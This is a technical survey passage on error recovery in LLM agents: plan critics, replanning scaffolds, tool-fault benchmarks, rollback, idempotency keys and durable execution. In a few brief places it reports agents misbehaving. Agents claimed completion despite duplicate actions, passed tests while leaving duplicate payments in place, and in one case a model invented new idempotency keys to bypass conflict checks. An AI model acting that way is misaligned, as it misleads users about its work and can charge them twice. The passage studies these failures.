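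Some measured corrections may not come from better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) notes that a first answer can be marked wrong because the model ran out of space or used a format the grading program couldn't read. A revision that fixes only the format then looks like self-correction, and one that breaks only the format looks like harm. Voting can sometimes prevent real harm. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), the model revises several independent answers and then takes a vote, which can outweigh a few bad revisions.

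### Criticising the plan before acting

Reflecting only after a failure may be too late if the failure deleted something. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a critic review the plan before the agent acted on it. To give the critic specific errors to look for, they first ran an agent three times on each of a set of training questions and selected the questions with both successes and failures. A language model compared these runs and summarised the planning errors that distinguished the failures from the successes. After some editing by hand, three types of error remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an unsuitable tool, and checking content too superficially.

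During a task, a reflector compares each new plan with this list and revises the plan if it finds a match. If the agent later gets stuck, it makes a new plan, which the reflector also checks. In one run, an agent looking for a symbol on a defunct website had failed for 14 steps. It then planned to fetch a picture of the site from a web archive. The reflector flagged that the agent's tools couldn't retrieve images that way and suggested reading the archived page's text instead, which led to the answer three steps later.

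The main test was the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants, with a limit of 20 steps.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without added reflection | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| With Self-Refine | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| With Reflexion | 49.7% | 52.7% |
| With PreFlect | 58.2% | 59.4% |

With GPT-4.1, PreFlect solved 14 more tasks than Reflexion, and it raised the cost of the whole test by 18%, from $46 to $54. Its lead fell to one task without the list of errors, when the agent scored 50.3%, and the agent scored 51.5% without replanning during the run. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, PreFlect beat the other methods with GPT-4.1 but tied with Self-Refine on correct answers with Gemini.

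The reflector flagged problems in 74% of the plans it examined. Some of those plans would probably have worked, since the plain agent solved nearly half the tasks without this review. Revising a good plan may do little harm if the new plan is also good, but frequent false alarms would make it hard to rely on the reflector to judge whether an irreversible action is safe.

### Keeping lessons out of sight until needed

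Reflexion's notes come from earlier attempts at the same task. Later methods carry lessons over to new tasks, where a lesson may not apply. ACE, one of these methods, keeps a growing playbook of advice in the agent's context. On WebShop, an agent with ACE's playbook found a product that matched the request but never bought anything, because it followed rules learned from an earlier failure and kept comparing alternatives.

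*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such cases were typical. Deleting the lessons about failures from ACE's playbook raised its average reward on new WebShop tasks from 0.335 to 0.391. On Mind2Web Replay, a test built from recorded website tasks, the share of steps completed rose from 56.2% to 64.3%. On average, then, the harm these lessons did where they didn't apply outweighed their benefit elsewhere.

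Sentry stores its lessons outside the agent's context. At each step, it examines the proposed action and the five most recent rounds of reasoning, action and observation. If the action has an invalid format, Sentry prompts the agent to correct it. If the agent is repeating itself, making no progress or relying on claims that its observations don't support, Sentry diagnoses the problem, retrieves up to five lessons about similar failures and uses them to guide the next step. It then monitors up to ten further rounds and stores a new lesson only if the agent has stopped the faulty pattern and returned to useful work. It judges this without access to the task's final score.

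With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, Sentry improved on the unassisted agent on all four benchmarks. The best rival in the table is the strongest of four other systems that step in during a run.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | Best rival | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (average reward) | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld (checks passed in everyday apps) | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 20% | 24% | 30% |
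| Mind2Web Replay (steps completed) | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

Ji and colleagues isolated the effect of the guidance by copying the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry had diagnosed a behavioural failure. One copy received guidance and the other continued without it. The guided copies recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases, compared with 33.5% for the unguided copies. The guided copy ended with a higher score in 74 pairs, the same score in 101 and a lower one in 25. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished runs because both copies faced the same error. The results also show that fixing the immediate problem often leaves the final score unchanged.

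In a separate test, the agent kept Sentry's help but also had the full playbook in its context throughout. Its WebShop reward fell from 0.364 to 0.296, although the playbook contained the same lessons. Removing the check on whether help was needed made Sentry step in too readily and cut reward to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent earned alone. A rival system shows how unneeded help can do harm. In one task, its warning that the page hadn't changed got the agent out of a search loop. In another, the page hadn't changed because the agent was correctly selecting product options, and the warning made it leave the page and buy the item without those options.

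Storing only checked recoveries also helped, since WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.343 when Sentry stored lessons without checking them. But the same model acts as agent, detector and judge, and human annotators disagreed with about 18% of its judgements on whether the agent had recovered, so Sentry probably still stores some bad lessons. Ji and colleagues also found gains with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, but they did not test frontier models, which may fail in other ways.

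Sentry examines only five rounds at a time, which limits it most when errors are silent. In the shop example, the faulty copy command would have looked like normal progress, and by the time the odd total appeared, the command would have been far outside those five rounds.

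## Making a plan and revising it

Noticing an error does little good if the agent keeps following the same plan. Any plan a ReAct agent has is in its thoughts, mixed in with the rest of the context. A plan-and-execute scaffold keeps the plan as a separate list, so it can track the agent's progress and replace the parts that no longer fit.

Such a scaffold works roughly like this:

1. A *planner*, usually a language model, receives the goal and the first observation and writes a list of subgoals.
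2. An *executor*, which may be the same model with a different prompt, takes the next subgoal and calls tools until it finishes or gives up.
3. A *check* compares the result with what the plan expected at that point.
4. A *replanning rule* decides whether the executor moves on, tries again or hands the task back to the planner.

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaPlanner*, put the main options into symbols. Let g be the goal, cₜ the context at step t and P₀ the first plan. An open-loop agent carries out P₀ whatever happens. An agent with feedback but a fixed plan chooses each action as aₜ = π(g, cₜ, P₀), so it can adjust its next action but not the steps after it. An agent that replans also updates the plan:

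Pₜ = ρ(g, cₜ, Pₜ₋₁)

Both π and ρ stand for calls to the language model. Suppose an error message at step 6 of the shop example had shown that the two tables store different dates. An agent with a fixed plan could correct the copy command, but it would still plan to delete the old table at step 20. An agent that replans could postpone the deletion until it had compared the dates. Sun and colleagues count ReAct among the fixed-plan methods, which is a little harsh, since a ReAct agent can also revise its plan in a thought.

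### When to call the planner again

AdaPlanner calls the planner when a check fails. It writes the plan as a Python program in which each subgoal ends with an assertion, a condition that must hold before the program continues. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to put clean lettuce on the dining table. It tried to clean the lettuce while away from the sink, which the game doesn't allow, so an assertion failed. The planner then received a report of the agent's location, what it was holding and its last three exchanges with the game. The new plan sent the agent to the sink first, and the agent resumed at step 3 instead of restarting the game.

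The assertions serve the same purpose as Shakey's kernels, but the language model writes them, so they catch only the problems it tests for. The shop agent's row count was one such check, and it passed.

With GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner solved 80.6% of 134 ALFWorld games, compared with 47.8% for ReAct and 53.0% for Reflexion. With GPT-3, its lead over Reflexion was less than four points. A test on simple computer tasks gives better evidence that replanning helped. On nine tasks where the web page changed in response to the agent's actions, AdaPlanner scored 91.1%, while RCI, a method that corrects only the next action, scored 81.6%. On 44 tasks without such feedback, AdaPlanner scored 93.2% and RCI 92.7%. But replanning can't explain AdaPlanner's whole lead in ALFWorld. When Sun and colleagues had the model plan in ordinary language instead of code, its success rate on those games fell from 81% to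 46%, about the same as ReAct's.

In *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), the agent plans only after an attempt fails. An executor first attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, a planner splits the task into subtasks, usually three to five, and the executor attempts each one. If a subtask fails, the planner splits it in the same way, down to a set depth. The planner joins subtasks with AND if the agent must do them all in order, or with OR if one success is enough. For example, it splits "find a mug" into "find a mug on the countertop" OR "find a mug in the cabinet".

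Prasad and colleagues compared this with a fixed plan on ALFWorld, WebShop and TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items from recipes. All four methods used GPT-3.5.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no separate plan | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Fixed plan | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Reflexion, retrying the whole task | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT, splitting what fails | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

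On WebShop, agents with a fixed plan did much worse than agents with no plan. ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion, so extra calls don't explain its gains. It also planned more on harder tasks. In TextCraft, it used an average of 1.9 levels of planning for recipes with two levels of ingredients and 2.8 for recipes with three.

The method's weak point is that it relies on the executor's own report of "task completed" or "task failed" to decide whether to split a task. In these games, which give plenty of feedback, the reports closely matched the true results. But if the executor wrongly reports success, the task is never split, so Prasad and colleagues suggest adding external verifiers where self-assessment is unreliable.

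In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) have the planner write a new plan after every step. They argue that a fixed plan can't use information the agent discovers later, and that an executor may follow it blindly even after a search returns nothing. In their example, a user wants to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project. The first plan can only tell the executor to find that person. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner puts the person's name into the next plan, so the plan also serves as a memory.

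On WebArena-Lite, a test of web navigation, an untrained model scored 9.85% alone and 14.21% with a separate planner and executor. The full system reached 57.58%, but Erdogan and colleagues had also trained both parts on synthetic examples, so the whole gain can't be attributed to replanning.

Replanning at every step of a 40-step task takes about 40 planner calls, while a scaffold that replans only on failure may need two or three. Fewer calls also make it more practical to use a stronger model as the planner. In ADaPT's tests, adding GPT-3.5 as a planner for the weaker LLaMA-2-70B raised its ALFWorld success rate from 20.4% to 43.3%.

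Each rewrite can also make a good plan worse. If a planner rewrote the plan at every step and had a 1% chance of dropping a necessary step each time, it would drop at least one in about a third of 40-step tasks (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33). A later rewrite might restore the missing step, but perhaps too late to help.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a more selective rule for replanning. Before acting, the executor is instructed to assess the current state for itself and check the facts that the planner's subgoal depends on. If its assessment differs from the planner's in a way that doesn't affect the next useful action, the executor may carry on. If a premise looks false, or if the right action depends on an uncertain fact, the executor sends its evidence to the planner for reconsideration. This avoids replanning over trivial surprises but relies on the executor to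 identify them correctly.

### Repairing a plan or starting over

An agent that replans can repair the old plan or write a new one. AdaPlanner repairs the plan by keeping the finished subgoals and saved variables and rewriting the rest, then continues from the point of failure. ADaPT repairs less of the plan, replacing only the subtask that failed. Reflexion restarts the whole task, including any parts that went well. Plan-and-Act writes a new plan at each step, but it starts from the current state and receives the earlier plans and actions as input.

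Repairing a plan takes less effort than writing a new one and preserves finished work. But it also keeps the assumptions behind that work, as Magentic-One's orchestrator did when it got stuck in loops. A new plan may rest on the same false assumption if that assumption is still in the planner's context.

Repairing the plan therefore makes sense when the failure has a local cause, such as the agent being in the wrong room. Making a new plan makes sense when new evidence contradicts something that several finished steps relied on, as the odd December total does in the shop example. Repairing the plan at that point would probably mean rerunning the report.

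### Can language models plan at all?

All these scaffolds rely on a language model to plan, and for several years there was little good evidence that these models could do so. *PlanBench* (2022) tests them on Blocksworld, a toy problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, and even GPT-4 failed most of the test cases.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. But the models have broad, approximate knowledge of how people do things, so they proposed using them to suggest candidate plans for an external verifier to test. The verifier must be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a plan that is invalid under its model of the task. If it rejects a candidate, the language model can suggest another. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that this combination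 keeps the guarantees of traditional planning programs while handling a wider range of problems.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, on PlanBench. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models received a formal description of each task and had to write a complete plan without tools. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task. A second version of the tasks replaced all meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

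| Planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, so it may have drawn on examples from its training. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in those four it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were random. The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. However, they still need far more computation than a classical planner, which runs on a single processor core and typically finishes within seconds.

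The case for an external checker has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on a validation program to tell valid plans from invalid ones. Such a program can only check a plan against a formal description of the task. These tasks came with complete descriptions and nothing changed while the model was planning, so the results don't show what a model does when a valid plan stops working.

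### When the first route closes

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested how agents revise their plans by breaking those plans on purpose. They wrote 830 questions about the contents of databases and 4,450 functions for looking things up. The functions had names like "function_987", so an agent had to search their descriptions to find useful ones. Every question had at least two solutions with no functions in common. As soon as the agent called a function from one of the solutions, the environment disabled that function and returned an instruction to try a different one.

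| Model | Correct, nothing disabled | Correct, first right function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its accuracy, although the message was explicit and another solution always existed. Most failures occurred because the agent didn't find that solution. In 53% to 66% of failures, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 received only the three relevant functions, without having to search, disabling one barely reduced its accuracy. With about 80 irrelevant functions added to the list, its accuracy after a fault fell below 40%. Backup solutions that took several calls were not noticeably harder than those that took one.

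*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from PlanBench, is a harder test run on newer models. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and the shortest solution to each task takes five to nine tool calls. The agent has 100 turns and can use only the tools it has found by searching. With nothing blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2%, GPT-5.4 51.9% and Llama 3.3 70B 19.0%. The other five models, GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models, solved almost none.

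Liu and colleagues then blocked tools that the solutions depended on, always leaving at least one route to the answer. With a single route left, GPT-5.4's score fell from 51.9% to around 30%. When that route was the longest one, the score fell to 11.36%. The length of the detour had a large effect here but little in *Hell or High Water*, where no problem needed more than three steps.

The newer models also seem to overlook useful tools they have already found. Liu and colleagues examined failed runs for tool calls that brought the agent no closer to an answer. In the version without blocking, 78.0% of these calls came after the agent had found a tool that would have helped. The agent tended to use the tool it had found most recently, but the useful one was often further back in its search history.

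In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the agent made some progress, took an unhelpful step and never made progress again. Across four models, the agent got back on track in only 3.0% of failed runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover once they drift, but their count leaves out runs in which an agent drifted, recovered and succeeded.

Prompting agents to persist didn't help much in one experiment. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the scaffold told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though the scaffold could detect wrong answers, which an ordinary scaffold couldn't do.

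### When nothing reports the fault

The blocks in PlanBench-XL took three forms. A replacement tool could return an error message, return a useless value without any error (a silent fault), or do a related but different job, such as looking up the status of an order instead of a refund. Agents seldom called the tools that did a different job, which made up at most 3% of the replacement tools they called. Silent faults did the most harm. Agents passed the bad value on to a later tool after 42.2% of silent faults, and GPT-5.4 did so after 55.9%, even though some values were as odd as a refund status of "tuna". No agent passed an error message on to a later tool.

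Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, distinguished whether a tool fault is visible from whether it is permanent. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and each task contains a planned fault. The fault is either visible, such as a "service unavailable" message, or silent, such as a negative price. It is also either temporary, so that calling the tool again works, or permanent. They tested nine models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and three Qwen models.

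Each model attempted the tasks with an ordinary prompt and again with a warning that tools may fail. The warning also told the model to check whether results made sense, and said that other combinations of tools might work but that it should stop and report if none did. With no faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.3%. The table shows how often the models succeeded with each kind of fault.

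| Fault | Claude, no warning | Claude, warned | Gemini, no warning | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With the warning, Claude performed almost as well when there were visible, temporary faults as when there were none. It could evidently recover from these faults but often didn't without the warning. Gemini's success with silent, temporary faults rose more than sixfold, so it could detect many bad values once warned.

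These silent faults were easier to catch than many real ones because Zhu and colleagues designed them to be detectable by common sense. For example, a tool might report the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. An agent could not have detected the shop's wrong dates this way.

Zhu and colleagues also measured recovery separately from success. They counted a run as recovered if the agent retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route existed. With the warning, the recovery rate across the nine models was 81.4% for visible, temporary faults and 38.1% for visible, permanent ones. It was about 28% for silent, temporary faults and 18% for silent, permanent ones.

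Their measure of cost compares the number of tool calls the agent made after the fault, c, with the smallest number that would have sufficed, c*. For a successful run,

cost = 1 − c* / c

An agent that needed four calls and made eight has a cost of 0.5. With the warning, Claude's average cost for visible, temporary faults fell from 0.49 to 0.23. For silent, permanent faults, the average across all models was above 0.7, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of many wasted calls. But a failed run has a cost of 1 however few calls it made, so the high average may be mostly due to failed runs.

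### Detours and dead ends

ToolMaze also varies how an agent can work around a fault. Some tasks offer a direct substitute for the broken tool. In others, the agent has to replace a whole chain of tools, or handle several branches that each have their own alternatives. A quarter of the tasks have no alternative at all, so if the fault is permanent, the right response is to stop and say so.

When a visible fault was permanent and the model had no warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 68% of the tasks with a direct substitute, 38% of those that required a different chain and 28% of those with several branches. It succeeded in 5% of the tasks where the only correct response was to stop.

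In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, giving up in 77.3% of the failures that Liu and colleagues classified by how they ended, although every task had a solution, as stated in the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until its run ended, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B more often gave an answer that their evidence didn't support. When Wang and colleagues removed every correct function in *Hell or High Water*, Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, but Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. An agent that can't tell whether a task is still solvable will either give up too early or keep trying too long, and a rule that makes it more persistent reduces the first mistake but may increase the second.

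Bigger models alone may not solve this. Among the six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success when there were no faults, but only about 5 points in recovery. This is a rough estimate from six models by four developers, and all the models in these three tests are older than the frontier models of late 2026. Still, GPT-5.4 lost about two fifths of its accuracy in PlanBench-XL when only one route remained. GPT-4o had lost a similar share in *Hell or High Water*, where the tasks were much shorter.

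## Undoing an error: rollback, side effects and clean context

A better plan doesn't undo damage the agent has already done. An error can affect three kinds of state. In the shop example, it affected the agent's *context*, which still contains the false report about the copy, and the *environment it controls*, which is the database. An error may also have *outside effects*, such as a refund or an email to a customer, in systems the agent can't restore.

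A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the context, the environment or both, and *rollback* returns the agent to it. Rollback can't undo effects outside the saved state, such as a sent email. Those need *compensation*, a new action that counteracts the old one, such as refunding a double charge or sending a second email to correct the first. Compensation rarely reverses an error completely. For example, the customer was still charged twice for a while and may have acted on the first email.

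In the shop, restoring a database checkpoint from before the agent deleted the old table would bring back the order dates. Cutting the context back to before step 6 would remove the false statement about the copy. If the scaffold did only one of these, the agent's history would no longer match the database.

### Starting from a failed run

Most benchmarks start an agent in a clean environment, but Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes one that starts it in the environment left by another agent's failed attempt. Letta, which builds long-lived agents, had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the failed runs. Five other models then continued from where those runs ended.

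On Terminal-Bench, the five models averaged 26.3% from a fresh start and 11.2% when starting from failed runs. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score from a fresh start, 34.8%, but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a fresh start and came first in recovery. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving a task from scratch.

Some of the drop may be due to task difficulty, because Recovery-Bench contains only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, and these are probably harder than average. GPT-5 may simply be better at hard tasks. Five is also a small number of models for a claim about rankings.

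Letta also varied what the new agent received. The altered environment alone lowered scores considerably, adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered them further, and adding the full list of actions lowered them most. This is consistent with self-conditioning, in which errors in the context lead to more errors. It also suggests discarding a failed agent's history, but later experiments show that this can make results worse.

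### Rewinding files and context together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its run. Each time the model produces an output, the scaffold saves a checkpoint containing the context and a snapshot of the workspace files. The agent has two extra tools, one to list earlier checkpoints and one to return to a chosen one. Before going back, it must write a note about what it learned, such as a hypothesis it has ruled out. The scaffold then restores the files, cuts the context back to the same point and adds the note. It takes the results of earlier commands from a log instead of running them again, so a message sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out a second time.

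To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program describes the first requirement it doesn't meet. The run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed with AgentRewind and with each of three alternatives, averaged over three runs.

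| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart from the beginning with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4 mini, the lead over restarting was too small to distinguish from chance.

One task shows why an intermediate checkpoint can beat both continuing and restarting. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then build a catalogue, leaving six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. The agent that could only continue repaired the library but ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files. Its replacements didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. Restarting restored the files but discarded the repaired library, and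 none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, but it went back to just before that step, kept the repaired library and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs in which an agent got stuck and made two identical copies of each. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of these tasks, while agents that could only continue completed 8%. Because both groups started from the same failures, this is good evidence that rewinding itself helped.

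The size of the gain depends on the tasks. Many MettleBench tasks involve operations that are hard to reverse, such as rewriting a repository's history, so they suit a system that can restore files. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%, and restarting lowered it to 70.8%. The agents also had a checker that flagged incorrect work. Without one, an agent might not notice an error and so might never roll back. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so a payment made after the checkpoint is not reversed, and the agent may pay again on its second attempt.

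### A clean history of an uncorrected error

Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of AgentRewind to see which ones mattered. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when the scaffold restored the files but not the context, and to 51.2% without the notes. It fell furthest when the scaffold restored the context but not the files, so that the agent's history described files that had since changed. The success rate was then 43.9%, well below the 62.2% the model achieved without rewinding.

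Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze 319 runs of a planning task after an agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with different versions of the agent's history, while the wrong value stayed in the plan. The score was the share of the next few unsolved entries, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

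| History the model received | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Edited as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note giving the error and the right value | 66% |

The edited history lowered the score and the informative note raised it, although both contained the right value. A likely reason is that the edited history presented the entry as finished, so the model did not return to it. About three quarters of the note's benefit came from the one entry it corrected, so it helped largely by supplying an answer. The note also came as a message from the user, and models may give an error more weight when somebody else points it out.

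In a second experiment, using everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues controlled whether a database change had taken effect and whether the agent's history recorded it as successful. When the change was missing, a false report of success cut the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. A true report of success raised the rate from 38% to 49% when the change was present. False reports of failure led to repeated work. In tasks where the change had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

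These results are compatible with Letta's finding that more history made recovery harder. Letta's agents received an account of a failed agent's actions that didn't identify the mistake, while the helpful note in the planning task stated what was wrong and what the value should be. When a scaffold shortens an agent's context, it can probably drop the details of failed attempts, but it should keep an accurate record of any remaining damage.

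### Undoing a mistake without a checkpoint

An agent working on somebody's desktop often has no checkpoint to return to, so it has to undo its mistakes with the mouse and keyboard. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether computer-use agents can do this on Linux and Windows tasks.

Bang and colleagues began with successful runs, replayed each run's actions three times and kept the runs that succeeded every time. They then picked a point in the run as the target, had the agent deliberately go wrong from there and gave it a limited number of steps to recover. Because a screenshot can't show every change, such as an altered settings file, they also replayed the rest of the original actions from wherever the agent ended up. They counted a recovery only if the screen matched the target and the replayed actions then completed the task.

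The agents seldom went back when nobody told them to. On the Linux tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to the target in 27.0% of cases when it was allowed at most two steps, and in 6.4% when it was allowed up to ten. GPT-5.4 fell from 17.9% to 5.2%. An agent that corrects its mistake and carries on with the task counts as a failure because it has moved past the target, which may explain why more steps led to lower scores. Asking the agents to return to the target raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, so they had some ability that they didn't use unprompted. Open models trained specifically for computer use gained less. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken the ability to go back.

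They then added recovery to full tasks. A separate model checked for errors and chose a point to return to, and the agent tried to get back there by itself.

| Model | Tasks completed without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

With only two runs per setting, most of these differences are too small to be conclusive, but one run shows how a poor recovery can do harm. After the agent tried to recover, a terminal window covered the document, yet the agent kept scrolling for a font as if the font menu were still open. Exact restoration worked better. When the experimenters themselves returned EvoCUA-32B to an earlier point in runs it had failed, it solved more tasks than after a full restart with the same number of tries, especially when it had few tries.

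Agents that call software tools can reverse a change more precisely than agents using a mouse, but they also seldom succeed. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in simulated customer service and app tasks. Twelve models took over immediately after the errors. To recover completely, a model had to correct the error, avoid damaging anything else, finish the task and, if there was a user, tell them about the error.

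The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases without help. Telling it which action had been wrong didn't change this rate, but giving it instructions for the repair raised it to 27%. The average across all the models was 2% without help and 5% with instructions. These rates are low partly because some errors were impossible to correct. Dokme and colleagues proved this for 15 of the 129 errors and couldn't establish whether another 57 were correctable. GPT-6.1-sol faced 37 errors with a known fix and, with instructions, recovered completely from 20.

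Dokme and colleagues also found that an agent can pass a task's tests without fixing its error. Of 84 runs that passed the tests for an app task, 40 left the original error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. They traced 30 other runs state by state to find out when errors became permanent. In nine, they could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible, and it was always the wrong action itself. In those cases the agent would have needed a check or a checkpoint beforehand, because better detection afterwards would not have helped. In another 14, the error was still correctable when the run ended.

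### Why an agent may pay twice

Outside effects are harder still, because the agent may not know whether they happened. Suppose an agent asks a bank to transfer money and the connection times out. Either the request never arrived, or the bank made the transfer and its reply got lost. The agent therefore risks paying twice if it tries again and not paying at all if it doesn't.

Conventional software deals with this by attaching an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier, to the request. The program stores the key and sends it again with every retry. If the bank has already made the payment with that key, it returns the original result without paying again.

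This protection fails if a language model rewrites the request from scratch. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that crashes just after making a transfer. The scaffold restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so its context has no record of it. The agent writes a new request with a new key, and the bank accepts it as a second transfer. Turning off random sampling doesn't prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the model's output. The scaffold therefore has to store the key, rather than leave it to the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states the same rule for coding agents, which must send the same key when they retry a step.

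Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it also prevents some duplicates. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, frontier models checked first and repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%, because a check cannot distinguish a delayed request from a lost one until the delayed request arrives. Li proved that no strategy based on checking alone can avoid duplicates unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Giving every service a key reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

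Keys don't prevent every kind of harm from a retry. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed halfway, after some of its changes had taken effect. The agent then typically rewrote the code and ran it again. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample, they estimated the rate across all the recorded failures at about one in four. Twenty of the 30 recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. Four deleted existing data, such as items already in a shopping cart, and six made a new mistake that a key can't prevent, such as ordering the wrong product.

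In another test, a small model supplied its own keys. In one version, the scaffold reported three conflicts with finished work, and each time the model made up a new key to get around the conflict. Most of the recorded runs came from older models and involved a single shopping app, so current agents may do less harm.

### Resuming after a crash

Some tasks take weeks, mostly spent waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026), an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, gives the example of an agent that orders factory parts. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. The agent's process may well restart during that time.

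In durable execution, the program that runs the agent records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning but reads the recorded results of finished steps instead of repeating them. An agent that had already requested quotes, for example, gets back to where it was without requesting them again.

Durable execution keeps an agent from losing its place in a task. Prakash stresses that a durable run isn't necessarily correct, and leaves several problems to the scaffold's designer. The supplier may raise the price while the agent waits, a developer may change the code while a task is running, and the agent may never learn some outcomes. In the shop, durable execution would have preserved the error. The record would list the copy at step 6 as finished, so after a crash the agent would skip it and delete the old table.

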